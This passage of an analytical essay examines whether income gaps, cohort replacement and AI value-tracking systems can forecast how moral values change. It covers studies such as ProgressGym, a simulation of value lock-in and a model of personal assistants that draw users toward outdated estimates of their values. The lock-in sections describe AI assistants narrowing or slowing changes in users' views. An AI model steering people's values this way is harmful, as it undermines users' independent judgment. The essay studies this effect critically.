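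But movement between quartiles can also make the gap too small, because income in one year is a noisy measure of a person's lasting economic position. The student's low income is a poor guide to the security she grew up with or expects to have, and grouping people like her with people who stay poor shrinks the measured gap. A table based on average income over ten years might show a difference of more than 24 points. This would strengthen the correlation, but it would not show that income caused the difference.

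### Testing the gradient on the past

If the gap in values between income groups today shows how growth changes values, it should roughly predict how past growth changed them. The median income of the highest quartile is 18 times that of the lowest, or a little more than four doublings. Dividing the 24-point gap by the natural logarithm of 18 gives about 8 points per unit of log income, or about 6 points per doubling.

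Between 1990 and 2021, median household income in the United States rose by roughly a quarter after inflation, according to the Census Bureau. That is about a third of a doubling, so the gradient of 6 points per doubling predicts a rise in acceptance of about 2 points. In the GSS, acceptance rose by 49 points, from 13% to 62%. Economic output per person grew by around 60%, but using it instead of median income raises the prediction only to about 4 points. At this gradient, incomes would have had to grow several hundredfold to produce the whole rise.

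The GSS relied on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic and then moved largely online, which may have affected answers to sensitive questions. But the prediction would be wrong even without the online data, because the rise had already reached 44 points by 2018.

A defender of the projection can reasonably reply that income was only one cause among many, and the backtest doesn't rule out a true effect of 6 points per doubling. But it does show that other causes mattered more than ten times as much over three decades. A forecast for a richer society therefore depends mostly on how those causes change. They can also lower acceptance, which fell from 62% in 2021 to 55% in 2024. At 6 points per doubling, incomes would have had to drop by more than half to produce that fall.

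The 1990 figure also makes it very hard to believe that absolute income is the main influence. Only 13% of Americans were accepting that year. For the richest quarter to have reached 43%, the level of the poorest quarter in 2024, it would have had to contain more than four-fifths of all accepting Americans. In 2024, the richest quarter contained only about 30% of them. Poor Americans in 2024 were therefore almost certainly more accepting than rich Americans had been in 1990, despite having much less money.

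The record would fit equally well if people's views depended on how their income compares with others'. General growth would then have no effect on views, because a quarter of the population is always in the lowest quartile. A small effect of absolute income and an effect of rank both predict almost no change from 1990 to 2021, so the backtest can't be used to distinguish them. Their predictions for abundance differ greatly, however. If everyone's income rose tenfold, a lasting effect of 6 points per doubling would add about 20 points, while an effect of rank would add none.

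Predictions for a tenfold rise also go beyond the evidence. In the table, the gradient is flattest at the top, at 4.6 points per doubling, but four groups are too few to show whether it keeps flattening. A third of the highest quartile did not call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", so a high income is not sufficient for acceptance. Most high earners today also have demanding jobs, and many have degrees. People who received a similar income from an automated economy might have neither, and could hold different views.

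### Giving adults more money

Lotteries provide a better test of what money does, because chance decides who becomes richer. In *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedes who won large prizes with similar players who won small ones or nothing. In 2016, Statistics Sweden sent some of the players a questionnaire, without mentioning lotteries in the invitation. The 3,362 who replied had taken part in the draws 5 to 22 years earlier.

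Winners were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, by 0.044 standard deviations on an index of capital taxation for every $100,000 won. The researchers found no clear effect on views about redistribution, privatization, immigration or the environment, or on an index of moral values that combined seven questions about whether various behaviors are defensible.

To compare these effects with ordinary income gaps, Brännlund and colleagues converted each prize into yearly payments over twenty years. People whose incomes were $10,000 a year higher were 0.062 standard deviations more opposed to redistribution. Winning the equivalent of $10,000 a year barely changed views on redistribution (−0.002). The difference between these figures is larger than chance would readily produce, so most of the income gap in these views seems to have causes other than money.

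The results for capital taxes were different. The estimated effect of lottery money was about twice the income gap, although the two could be equal within the margin of error. Money may well cause this gap, most likely through self-interest. But whether people have a selfish reason to oppose a tax can depend on how rich they are relative to others. Sweden's former wealth tax applied only above a threshold, and if everyone became richer and the threshold rose at the same rate, nobody would have a new reason to oppose it. So even a proven effect of one person becoming richer may not occur when a whole society does.

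In the Swedish study, lottery money worth $10,000 a year changed the index of moral values by 0.008 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.05 in either direction. The gap in Ghenis's table averages about 0.04 standard deviations per $10,000 between the lowest and highest quartiles, so the study can't exclude an effect of that size. Richer and poorer Swedes also barely differed on this index to begin with. So although the study is good evidence that income gaps in values can mislead, it is weak evidence about whether the gap in Ghenis's table does.

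Lottery studies have also found that wealth affects behavior much less than gaps between income groups imply. Turnout in Swedish national elections rises from about 65% among the poorest people to about 95% among the richest, but Brännlund and colleagues ruled out an effect of lottery wealth even a quarter as large as this gap implies. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) studied lottery players in Sweden and the United States and ruled out even effects on crime much smaller than the gap between income groups.

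Brännlund and colleagues found that differences in income and wealth predicted political preferences much less strongly within pairs of Swedish twins than in the population at large. The genes and upbringing that twins share must therefore account for part of the gap between income groups, but not all of it, because some differences remained even between identical twins.

Regular payments resemble abundance more closely than a single prize does. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports an experiment in which a nonprofit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Political preferences largely stayed the same. The results clearly differed from the usual pattern, in which people with higher incomes are more conservative on economic questions.

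There were small exceptions. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, toward both their own racial group and others. OpenResearch suggests that the money improved people's moods, which made them feel warmer toward other people. If so, the change might not outlast the payments.

These studies share a limitation that favors Ghenis. They examine people who became richer while the society around them stayed the same, whereas AI abundance would also change people's neighbors, schools and employers. A general rise in prosperity could change values even if a private windfall does not. But the gap between income quartiles is not evidence of such an effect, because rich and poor respondents in 2024 were living in the same society.

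### Comparing countries with themselves

Comparing countries offers evidence about society-wide growth, and the most thorough debate concerns democracy. In the 1990s, richer countries were much more democratic than poorer ones. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) reports that a country with twice another's income per person scored, on average, about 0.13 higher on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. Many political scientists had concluded from such comparisons that growth makes countries democratic.

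Acemoglu and colleagues pointed out that some feature of a country's history could have produced both wealth and democracy. They therefore used country fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time. For example, they tested whether Colombia becomes more democratic, relative to the general trend, as it becomes richer. They did not count the fact that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia as evidence that wealth produces democracy.

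The relationship between income and democracy disappeared when Acemoglu and colleagues looked at changes within countries. Countries whose incomes grew faster between 1970 and 1995 did not become noticeably more democratic than the rest, and the same was true between 1900 and 2000. Income and democracy did rise together over the past 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because countries set out on different paths at critical moments, such as European colonization, and some of these paths led to both prosperity and democracy. They allow that income might instead take centuries to affect democracy.

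Other economists dispute the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to produce insignificant effects and that a small change in the estimation reveals a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds significant effects that differ between former colonies and other countries, and among the former colonies. If that is correct, a single slope estimated by comparing rich and poor countries would mislead a forecaster even where income matters.

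Fixed effects remove only causes that stay constant, and they can increase the bias from errors in measured income. Democracy is also an institution, and it can collapse in a coup while the public's values stay the same. The study is useful here mainly for its method, which researchers could apply to values by asking whether acceptance of same-sex relations rose faster in countries or regions where incomes grew faster.

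### Prosperity in childhood

The best theoretical support for Ghenis's projection comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose work Ghenis cites. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) begins with the scarcity hypothesis that people give priority to whatever they most urgently lack. People who can take food and safety for granted therefore give more weight to freedom, belonging and self-expression, which Inglehart calls postmaterialist values. People with these values also tend to be more tolerant of minorities and more supportive of gender equality.

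If the theory were only about scarcity, it would support the projection well, because people who became richer would worry less about survival and move toward the views of those who are already secure. Inglehart also gives a reason to expect prosperity to have large effects. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over in six Western European countries. Postmaterialists outnumbered materialists among people aged 18 to 25, who had grown up during the postwar boom.

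But Inglehart adds a socialization hypothesis, that people's basic values reflect the conditions of their youth and change relatively little afterward. If so, prosperity changes a society mainly through cohort replacement. It affects children first, and they begin to reach voting age ten or fifteen years later. The hypothesis conflicts with the premise that adults change their views when their incomes rise. It also implies that Ghenis's table sorts people by the wrong income, because their values should depend on how secure they felt as children, not on what they earned in 2024.

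The national average changes much more slowly if abundance mainly affects people raised in it than if it also persuades existing adults. Suppose abundance arrives in 2030, the first adults raised in it appear in 2042, and they are 11 points more accepting than the adult population would otherwise be. If one adult in sixty is replaced each year, people raised in abundance will make up a third of adults in 2062, raising the national average by less than 4 points. Adults who were already 30 when abundance arrived would hardly have changed.

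Inglehart also holds that a sense of security is the crucial condition, and that income only partly produces it. He would not expect Kuwait, though wealthy, to be especially postmaterialist, because inequality and ineffective government left many people there unable to take survival for granted. On this view, AI that doubled average incomes but left people afraid of losing their livelihoods might change values very little. A generous welfare state could change them more, even with less economic growth.

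Experiments provide mixed evidence on whether money affects people through their upbringing. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that cash transfers to American households had no effect on whether parents voted, but made children from initially poorer families more likely to vote as adults. This fits Inglehart's theory, but Brännlund and colleagues found no such effect on the children of Swedish lottery winners. Both studies measured voting, a behavior that may respond to money differently than moral views do.

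### How much adults change in prosperous times

Inglehart followed European cohorts from 1970 to 2000 and found that they did not become more materialist as they aged. Their priorities moved up and down with inflation but, in his account, returned to about where they had started. He concluded that aging had no effect. But as with any cohort data, the lack of lasting change could also mean that aging and rising prosperity canceled each other out.

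In *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, Tormos (2012) used the same six countries to argue that adults had changed more than Inglehart allowed. His index was the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists. To remove replacement, he calculated how the index would have moved if the cohorts present in 1970 had kept their sizes and no new cohorts had joined them. He then fitted straight lines to both series for 1970 to 1999. The line for the real population rose by 26.8 points, while the lines without replacement rose by 16.9 to 20.5 points, depending on when he dropped the shrinking oldest cohorts. By this calculation, 63% to 76% of the change took place within cohorts.

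That share depends heavily on the fitted lines. The index rose by only 15 points, from −27.6 in 1970 to −12.3 in 1999. Combining the cohorts' 1999 scores with their 1970 sizes gives an index of about −24, so comparing the first and last years attributes only about 4 of the 15 points to change within cohorts. The straight lines are steeper because materialism was high around 1980 and then declined. The two-year comparison isn't clearly better, because it relies on only two surveys and ignores the years between them. Together, these results suggest that adults' answers changed a good deal over these decades, but it is uncertain how much of the change lasted.

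The wording of the index adds to the uncertainty. Respondents chose two goals for their country from a list of four, one of which was fighting rising prices. Someone could have chosen that goal in 1980, when inflation was high, and a different one in 1990 without any change in their underlying values. Tormos found that the index followed inflation, but he attributes the upward trend to broader growth in economic security, including higher incomes and stable employment.

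*The Rhythm of Modernization* (Tormos 2020) reports a similar pattern for moral views, which are closer to Ghenis's question. Many baby boomers who were churchgoing and morally conservative when young became tolerant later in life. In the United States, too, most of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations after 2002 came from change within cohorts. Adults can therefore change a great deal during prosperous decades, probably more than Inglehart's theory allows. But during those decades Americans also saw more openly gay people, heard new arguments and lived through changes in the law. We can't separate the effect of prosperity from the effects of these other changes just by observing that incomes and acceptance both rose.

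### Reading history sideways

The sociologist Arland Thornton calls the habit of treating one group's present as another group's past or future "reading history sideways." The *Reading History Sideways Overview*, a summary of his book, describes how European scholars arranged the societies of their own time along a single path of development. They placed northwest Europe furthest along, used the societies they considered less advanced as evidence of Europe's past, and treated Europe's present as the future of Asia and Africa.

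The method led scholars who saw large extended families and arranged marriages elsewhere to assume wrongly that northwest Europe must once have had them too. The University of Michigan's *Family Myths* reports that, according to research based on historical records, northwest Europeans lived in small nuclear families and chose their own spouses for love as early as the 1300s.

A forecaster who uses income quartiles to predict values under abundance makes the same assumption, that poor Americans will take on the values of rich Americans as their incomes grow. Ordering people by income is less arbitrary than ranking cultures, and members of the same society share more history than societies on different continents. But the forecaster still hasn't observed anyone's values change as their income grew.

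Ruggles (2006), in *Response to Thornton's response to my critique of Reading History Sideways*, agrees with Thornton that the method can mislead but argues that most of the conclusions scholars reached with it were true. For example, the nineteenth-century writer Frédéric Le Play described a decline in families where one married child stayed with the parents to inherit the farm. American records suggest a similar decline, with the share of people aged 65 or over who lived with both a child and a child-in-law falling from 26.0% in 1860 to 8.2% in 1960.

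Ruggles also notes that these writers did more than compare societies. Le Play and his researchers visited peasants and asked about their youth and their families' histories, so they had evidence of change over time. This suggests that the income gap can supply a hypothesis about which way values will move, but researchers then have to check it against people or places that actually became richer. The record since 1990 shows how far off estimates of the size and timing of the change can be when they come from comparisons made at a single point in time.

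### What would justify a projection

A forecaster would first need evidence that higher income changes this value in adults. An experiment like OpenResearch's could provide it if the questionnaire asked about same-sex relations before, during and well after the payments. If the payments had doubled recipients' incomes, the gradient would predict a difference of about 6 points between the two groups. With 1,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference that large.

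Such an experiment would still miss the effects of living in a richer society. To measure those, researchers could compare regions where incomes grew at different rates for reasons unrelated to local values, such as the discovery of a natural resource. A fair test would use the income gradient from an early survey to make a prediction in advance, then check it against later surveys. It should include periods when acceptance fell, since a method tested only on rising trends will tend to look accurate.

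Researchers who want to use an income gap to forecast values would need to follow children whose families became richer and compare their adult values with those of similar children whose families did not. They would also need to measure economic security separately from income, because forecasts under Inglehart's theory differ between a society that shares its wealth and one that does not. Even then, the evidence would cover only the range of incomes that people in these studies had reached, and a projection beyond that range would need a much wider margin of error.

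With such results, a forecaster could project when values would change. For example, doubling income might raise acceptance by 1 point in people who were already adults and by 6 points in people who grew up with the higher income. If incomes doubled and stayed at that level, acceptance would rise by about 1 point at first. Once people raised with the higher income made up a third of adults, the rise would be just under 3 points. It would reach 6 points only after everyone who grew up with the lower income had died.

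## How to check an AI system that tracks or forecasts values

Income gaps are only one basis for a forecast. Researchers have also begun to build AI systems that follow changing values or predict them, often from data that mix people who changed their minds with people who took someone else's place. Five checks help to find this problem:

- Who is in the data at each date? The sample may represent all adults in one year and only writers or internet users in another.
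- Do the groups keep their members? A group can keep its label while most of the people in it change.
- Does the system model births and deaths? If it doesn't, it treats every change as a change of mind.
- Did the measuring method change? New wording, a new way of interviewing or a new coding of the answers can look like a new opinion.
- Does the system influence the people whose values it measures? If so, it is partly measuring its own effect.

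With a language model, the prompt is part of the measuring method. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked four models World Values Survey questions using several kinds of prompt. For three of the models, asking how people in a country would answer moved the results toward the real answers more reliably than asking the model to play someone from that country.

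A model may also represent a different population from the one its users have in mind. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Generation Gap* that language models' answers lean toward the values of younger people, especially in comparison with the US population. A developer who treats these answers as the values of today's adults will include the effects of some cohort replacement that hasn't happened yet.

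### One model per century

*ProgressGym* is an early test bed for value-tracking systems. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the open language model Llama 3 in two sizes and trained a separate copy of each size on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time by answering moral questions, and an AI agent has to learn values from their answers.

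The first of ProgressGym's three tasks requires the agent to match each century's values as that century arrives, and the second requires it to anticipate the values of later centuries. Both tasks replace one century's model with the next at every step. Almost nobody alive in 1650 was still alive in 1750, so each step replaces almost the whole population. An agent can therefore do well on these two tasks without any information about whether people change their minds.

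In the third task, where the agent also influences society, a single model stands in for society through all the steps. At each step, the researchers retrain it on answers from the next century's model and then on answers from the agent. It is like one person who lives for nine centuries, learning from each new age and from an AI adviser. In a real society, what an adviser taught people in 1650 would reach people in 1750 only through what the first group passed on to others. The simulation contains no children, so it can't show whether new generations would escape the adviser's influence or inherit it.

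Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to study value lock-in, in which AI systems entrench present values. On its third task, agents that extended past trends scored at best 39.0 out of 45, and agents that only followed current values scored at best 38.6. A difference this small is weak evidence about which approach would work better in a society with births and deaths.

The data also change from century to century. About 69% of the text by length comes from a collection of legal documents, and much of the rest comes from a library of early English printed books. If lawyers and judges wrote most of the recent texts, part of the difference between the 17th-century and 21st-century models is due to the writers' professions. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models of the past, warns more generally that the written record is a biased sample of past behavior.

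The measuring method could also make past values look more like present-day ones. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw any historical text, and Qiu and colleagues used another modern model to clean the documents and turn old English into modern English. They acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

Newer historical models avoid much of this contamination because their developers train them from scratch. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on texts from before 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published before 1930. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages because they can insert present-day facts. These models are better evidence about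 a period's writing, but each covers everything up to a single cutoff, so measuring change would take a series of them trained on comparable writers. Representative opinion polls began only in the 1930s, so nobody can check such a model against what ordinary people thought in 1913.

A better test of influence would use shorter steps and several stand-ins of different ages. Every twenty years, researchers could replace the oldest stand-in with a new one that had learned from the older ones, from current events and perhaps from the AI agent. They could then vary how much the new stand-ins learned from each source.

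ProgressGym's project leader has since studied influence in a simulation and in records of real conversations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority whose view was based on theirs. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. No one entered or left the population, so the simulation does not show whether newcomers would have broken the consensus or joined it.

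The same study analyzed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. At each of three model updates, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster or rise more slowly. Different people may have been using the service after an update, so the study also compared the messages of each user in the most active 1% with the same user's earlier ones. The estimated effects on all six measures of variety were still negative, but only two were statistically significant. The evidence that individuals' ideas narrowed is therefore weaker than the evidence that the average conversation narrowed.

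### Groups defined by age band

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts values over six years instead of a century. The researchers used World Values Survey data from the United States (2006, 2011 and 2017) and China (2007, 2012 and 2018), and sorted respondents by sex, age, education and income into 23 American and 28 Chinese groups. They recorded each group's most common answer to each question, trained language models on the change between the first two surveys, and had the models predict the answers in the third.

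The fullest method also gave the model a short analysis of how three news events might have affected the group. The best score for American groups, on questions used in training, was 80 out of 100. The same model scored 54 with only a description of the group. But the comparison omits the simplest forecast, which is that each group will repeat its previous answer. Most values change little in six years, so this forecast could also score well. Without it, the results don't show how much the models learned about change.

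Pi and colleagues call a group's successive answers its trajectory, but the group's members change between surveys. The youngest age band, 18 to 44, spans 27 years. If people are spread evenly across those ages, 6/27 of the band, or 22%, is new after six years. The band from 45 to 59 spans only 15 years, so 40% of it is new. Over the 11 years between the first and third surveys, the figures are 41% and 73%. People also change groups when they finish degrees or get raises, even if they stay in the same age band.

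If the average answer differs by the same amount from each birth year to the next, replacement changes the average answer equally in both bands, because the average birth year in each moves forward by six years. The middle band is narrower, so a larger share of its members are new, but they were born only about 15 years after the people they replace, compared with 27 years in the younger band.

The American groups also fail the check on measurement. About 10% of respondents in the 23 groups had higher education in 2006, compared with 55% in 2011 and 48% in 2017. Education levels in the US did not change that much in five years, so the sampling or the coding of education must have changed. The models learned from changes in values between 2006 and 2011, but "higher education" evidently covered different kinds of people in those two years.

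These problems affect the claim that younger groups are more sensitive to external changes. In the American data, the group whose answers changed most was young women with middle education and high incomes. It had seven respondents in 2011 and 18 in 2017. If 55% of such women in the population favored the same one of two answers in both years, the most common answer in samples this small would still differ between the two surveys nearly half the time.

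Even in large samples, the most common answer is a poor measure of change. Saha and colleagues found that it stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases where a country's answers had shifted, and changed in 8.5% of those where the answers had been stable. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" remained the most common answer.

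The Chinese result is harder to dismiss. The group that changed most there, young men with middle education and medium incomes, had 217 respondents in 2012 and 129 in 2018. Young adults may well be more responsive to events, as Mannheim thought and as American attitudes toward the police after 2020 suggest. But the youngest band is the only one that people enter from outside the survey's age range. If the newest cohorts differ from earlier ones more than the earlier ones differed from each other, this band will change most even if no adult responds to events.

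The method also does not show that events caused the changes. A language model wrote the analysis of each event's effect, and removing that analysis worsened predictions for American groups more than for Chinese groups. This shows only that the models' predictions for American groups depended more on the text, although the researchers infer that Americans are more susceptible to events.

The same surveys allow a fairer test. People aged 18 to 38 in 2011 were 24 to 44 in 2017, so researchers can compare those two groups and do the same for older cohorts. They should merge the smallest groups, use a consistent measure of education and compare the full spread of answers. If the youngest cohorts still change most, the claim will be much stronger, but linking the change to particular events will take a separate test.

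### Assistants that hold their users back

An AI system can also alter the values it tracks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and draws the user toward that estimate. The assistant has no opinions of its own, but it slows changes in its user's values because its estimate is always somewhat out of date.

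The model represents values as positions in a space. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that best fit current conditions. With social influence and random exploration left out, the equations are:

- change in V per step = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)
- change in M per step = λ × (V − M)

Here α is the assistant's influence on the user, w is how fast the user adapts to conditions, and λ is how fast the assistant learns. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures influence.

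Suppose conditions move at a steady speed v. After a while the user and the assistant move at that speed too, each some distance behind. To keep up, the assistant has to trail the user by v/λ. From there it pulls the user back by αv/λ per step. The user's own adaptation has to overcome this pull and also supply the speed v. If L is the user's distance behind conditions, then wL = v + αv/λ, which gives:

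L = v × (α + λ)/(λw)

The study's default settings are α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, so L is 40v. This means users hold the values that suited conditions 40 steps earlier. Without assistants, the lag would be 20 steps. More influence always increases the lag, and faster learning by the assistant reduces it.

The simulations keep the same 1,000 users throughout, with no deaths or new arrivals. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the model is reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation. But concerns about value lock-in are largely about longer periods, so it is worth testing how turnover changes the result.

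A small extension, which is not in their study, can show this. In each step, let a fraction d of users die and the same number of newcomers arrive, each with an assistant that starts at the newcomer's own values. If the newcomers hold the values that fit current conditions, the average lag becomes:

L = v × (λ + d + α)/((w + d)(λ + d) + αd)

If the newcomers instead copy the current average of everyone's values, it becomes:

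L = v × (λ + d + α)/(w(λ + d))

The table uses the default values and a turnover of 2% per step.

| Newcomers | Lag with assistants, in steps | Lag without assistants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 |
| Hold values that fit current conditions | 21 | 14 |
| Copy the current average | 37 | 20 |

When newcomers form their values from the world as they find it, turnover cuts the lag nearly in half, and the part due to assistants falls by more than half, from 20 steps to about 7. When newcomers copy their elders, the assistants still add about 17 steps. A model with a fixed population can therefore overstate lock-in greatly or only slightly, depending on how children acquire their values. Real upbringing is presumably between the two.

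The lag also depends on where a newcomer's assistant starts. A company might start each new user's assistant from the average of its existing assistants' estimates. If newcomers hold values that fit current conditions, the lag is then 29 steps instead of 21. If they copy the average, it is 40, the same as with no turnover. In this model, a company can limit lock-in by letting each new user's assistant learn from that user alone.

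These results depend on how long a step is. If one adult in sixty is replaced each year, a turnover of 2% per step means a step lasts a little over a year. At that pace, an assistant would take about eight years to close half the gap to its user's values, which is implausibly slow for a system that talks to the user every day. If a step lasts a week, turnover per step is about 0.03%, and even newcomers who fit current conditions reduce the lag only from 40 weeks to a little over 39. Turnover matters in this model only if people and their assistants adapt slowly compared with the length of a generation.

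Another assumption in the model is that values closer to current conditions are better for users. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, as when human rights protections erode, and that a pull toward older values could then protect people. A shorter lag is better only if the drift is welcome. Whether a system should follow newcomers at all is a separate moral question.

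In another version of the model, conditions respond to people's values, as institutions do in a democracy. Assistants then slow changes in those conditions. If institutions adjust toward the average user at a rate of 0.05 per step, the formula for this version gives a pace of change that is half the outside rate without assistants and a third of it with them. A value-tracking system would record slow change and could misclassify it as stability, even though its own influence was part of the cause. To detect this, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who had no assistant, preferably chosen at random.

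### The forecast for 2024

Ghenis also asked language models to forecast GSS results. The most informative test concerned the share of Americans who call same-sex relations "not wrong at all." Ghenis gave GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, six earlier results, ending with 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The survey recorded 55%.

Simpler methods would have done better than GPT-4o. Repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by 7 points instead of 14, and a straight line through the same six results gives about 61%. GPT-4o's forecast is close to what the average yearly rise since 2010 would have produced. The list of earlier results also left out 2022, when acceptance was 61% and the rise had already stopped.

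Separating cohort replacement from within-cohort change would have given a reason to doubt GPT-4o's prediction of a 7-point rise. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's decomposition, replacement added about half a point a year between 2002 and 2018, or 1.5 points over three years. Most of the predicted rise therefore had to come from adults continuing to change their answers, and that part of the trend had been unsteady for decades.

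The measured fall appeared at every age:

| Age | 2021 | 2024 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 79% | 69% | −10 |
| 30–44 | 68% | 61% | −7 |
| 45–64 | 61% | 51% | −10 |
| 65 and over | 53% | 45% | −8 |

Cohort replacement can't explain this. About 5% of adults are replaced in three years, so even if all the newcomers disapproved and everyone they replaced had approved, acceptance would have fallen by only 5 points. In practice, the people who die are less accepting than average. People also age from one band into the next, but this should mostly have raised acceptance. A fifth of the people aged 30 to 44 in 2024 had been under 30 in 2021, when that age group was the most accepting. Their arrival should have raised acceptance in the 30 to 44 band by about 2 points, but it fell by 7.

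The GSS's move online may explain part of the fall. According to Ghenis, the 2021 survey mixed web, telephone and face-to-face interviews, and later surveys relied mainly on web questionnaires. People may admit disapproval more readily online than to an interviewer, which would lower measured acceptance as the share of web responses grew. NORC has published no official correction for such effects, and Ghenis did not adjust for them.

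The timing suggests that interview method was not the main cause of the fall. Acceptance rose by 5 points between 2018 and 2021, when the method changed most, and fell by only one point between 2021 and 2022. Most of the fall came after 2022, when the method was broadly the same. Support for same-sex marriage has also fallen in Gallup's polls, which are a separate series with a different question.

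The mix of respondents also seems to have mattered. Acceptance fell by 5 points among Democrats, 2 among independents and 7 among Republicans. Total acceptance fell by 7 points, but it would have fallen by less than 5 if each group had made up a third of the sample throughout. The remaining 2 or 3 points must reflect a change in the party mix, either because people left the Democratic Party or because the 2021 survey reached too many Democrats. A panel that recorded each person's party in both years could distinguish between these explanations.

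In a broader test, Ghenis gave an older model, GPT-3.5, results on 16 GSS questions up to 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 results. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures. But the model's training data ran to September 2021, when GSS results up to 2018 were already public, so the data may have covered eight of the 14 years it was supposed to forecast.

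Ghenis also published GPT-4o's long-range forecasts for acceptance of same-sex relations, with intervals widened to match its past errors. The forecasts are 66% in 2030, 75% in 2050 and 80% in 2100. The 80% intervals for 2050 and 2100 are both 22 points wide, even though nearly everyone who was an adult in 2024 will have died by 2100 and most adults in that year have not yet been born. The method doesn't model births or deaths, so population replacement doesn't widen its intervals. For marijuana legalization, the upper limit in both 2050 and 2100 is 103%, which is impossible. Ghenis describes these figures as predictions to check later, not as reliable projections.

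Tests of newer models mostly concern past change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, against World Values Survey results from 40 countries since about 1999. It asked each model how a country's population would answer ten questions, with and without naming the year, and plotted the model's answers and the real ones on the same map of cultural values. The models generally placed countries near their most recent surveyed positions, but several years behind. They captured only part of the actual change and showed movement where there had been little.

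They also rarely reproduced reversals, the kind of change that GPT-4o missed in 2024. This is fairly strong evidence that the weakness did not end with GPT-4o, because the survey results were already public and the models only had to reconstruct them. But Daryani and colleagues did not supply a series of past results, as Ghenis did, and a model that recalls history poorly might still extend a given series well.

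Saha and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.4, found the same weakness with a different measure. They asked for predictions of a country's answers in two different years, then checked which year's real results each prediction resembled more. Where opinion had shifted, both predictions were closer to the same year's results in 80–87% of cases, and each was closer to its own year's results in only 9–15%. A developer could therefore change the date in a prompt and get back nearly the same population.

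A convincing test of forecasting would record a model's predictions for many questions before the next survey, then compare them with two simple forecasts, one that repeats the last result and one that extends the past trend in a straight line. The model would also forecast cohort replacement and change within cohorts separately. Evaluators could then credit it for predicting the steady effect of replacement and see whether it had misjudged how adults would change.

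### Turnover among the people who rate AI outputs

Tomašev and colleagues point out that training a language model on raters' comparisons of answers ties it to what those raters preferred at the time. They also cite evidence that such training has moved models toward the opinions of liberal people with more education and higher incomes. Collecting new ratings for each version of a model would capture more recent preferences, but the new raters may be different people.

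Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether they prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, and 60% choose the cautious answer. A year later, half of the raters have left and the company has hired 500 new ones, perhaps through a contractor in a different country. Preference for caution has risen from 60% to 62% among those who stayed, but it is 40% among the newcomers. The new average is 51%, a fall of 9 points. The raters who stayed raised the average by 1 point, and turnover lowered it by 10.

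A system that followed the average would become blunter, even though the raters measured more than once had become slightly more cautious. A country replaces about one adult in sixty each year, but a company can replace its whole pool of raters in a month. Rater turnover can therefore shift apparent values much faster than generational turnover can, and these shifts need not resemble any change in the public.

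A company can fix this mostly by keeping better records. It can give each rater a permanent anonymous ID and record their birth year, their country and the date of every rating. It can also keep some raters from one round to the next and ask everyone a fixed set of comparisons under unchanged instructions. It can then measure how much the continuing raters changed their answers, allowing for how inconsistently people judge the same case twice. The formula that divides a national trend into within-cohort change and replacement also works for raters, with each person in place of a cohort.

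Raters who use AI systems every day may also have picked up some of their preferences from earlier versions of the model they are rating. The company can't detect this from records of who rated what. It would need to include some raters who seldom use such systems and check whether the two groups' ratings diverge over time.

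## Whether an AI system should follow value change caused by cohort replacement

A company with good records can tell how much of a shift in ratings came from new raters, but it still has to decide whether its system should follow the new raters. A society faces the same decision about its new generations. In the invented population of cohorts A to D, approval rose from 30% to 45% in twenty years, mostly because members of A died and members of D grew up. Collecting more data would not settle whether an AI system should treat 45% as its new target.

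The decision matters mainly for settings that many people share. An assistant helping one woman plan her week can follow her values and ignore the average. But its developer also has to choose how the assistant answers a user it knows nothing about, and a city that uses AI to rank building projects needs one set of priorities for everyone.

Whose values count now is a separate question from whether a change in values gives anyone a reason to think the new ones are better. Suppose a university opens in a quiet town, and the students outvote the older residents on how late bars may stay open. The students' votes count because they live there. But their arrival doesn't show that late closing is a good idea, and none of the older residents has changed their mind.

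### The case for following the living

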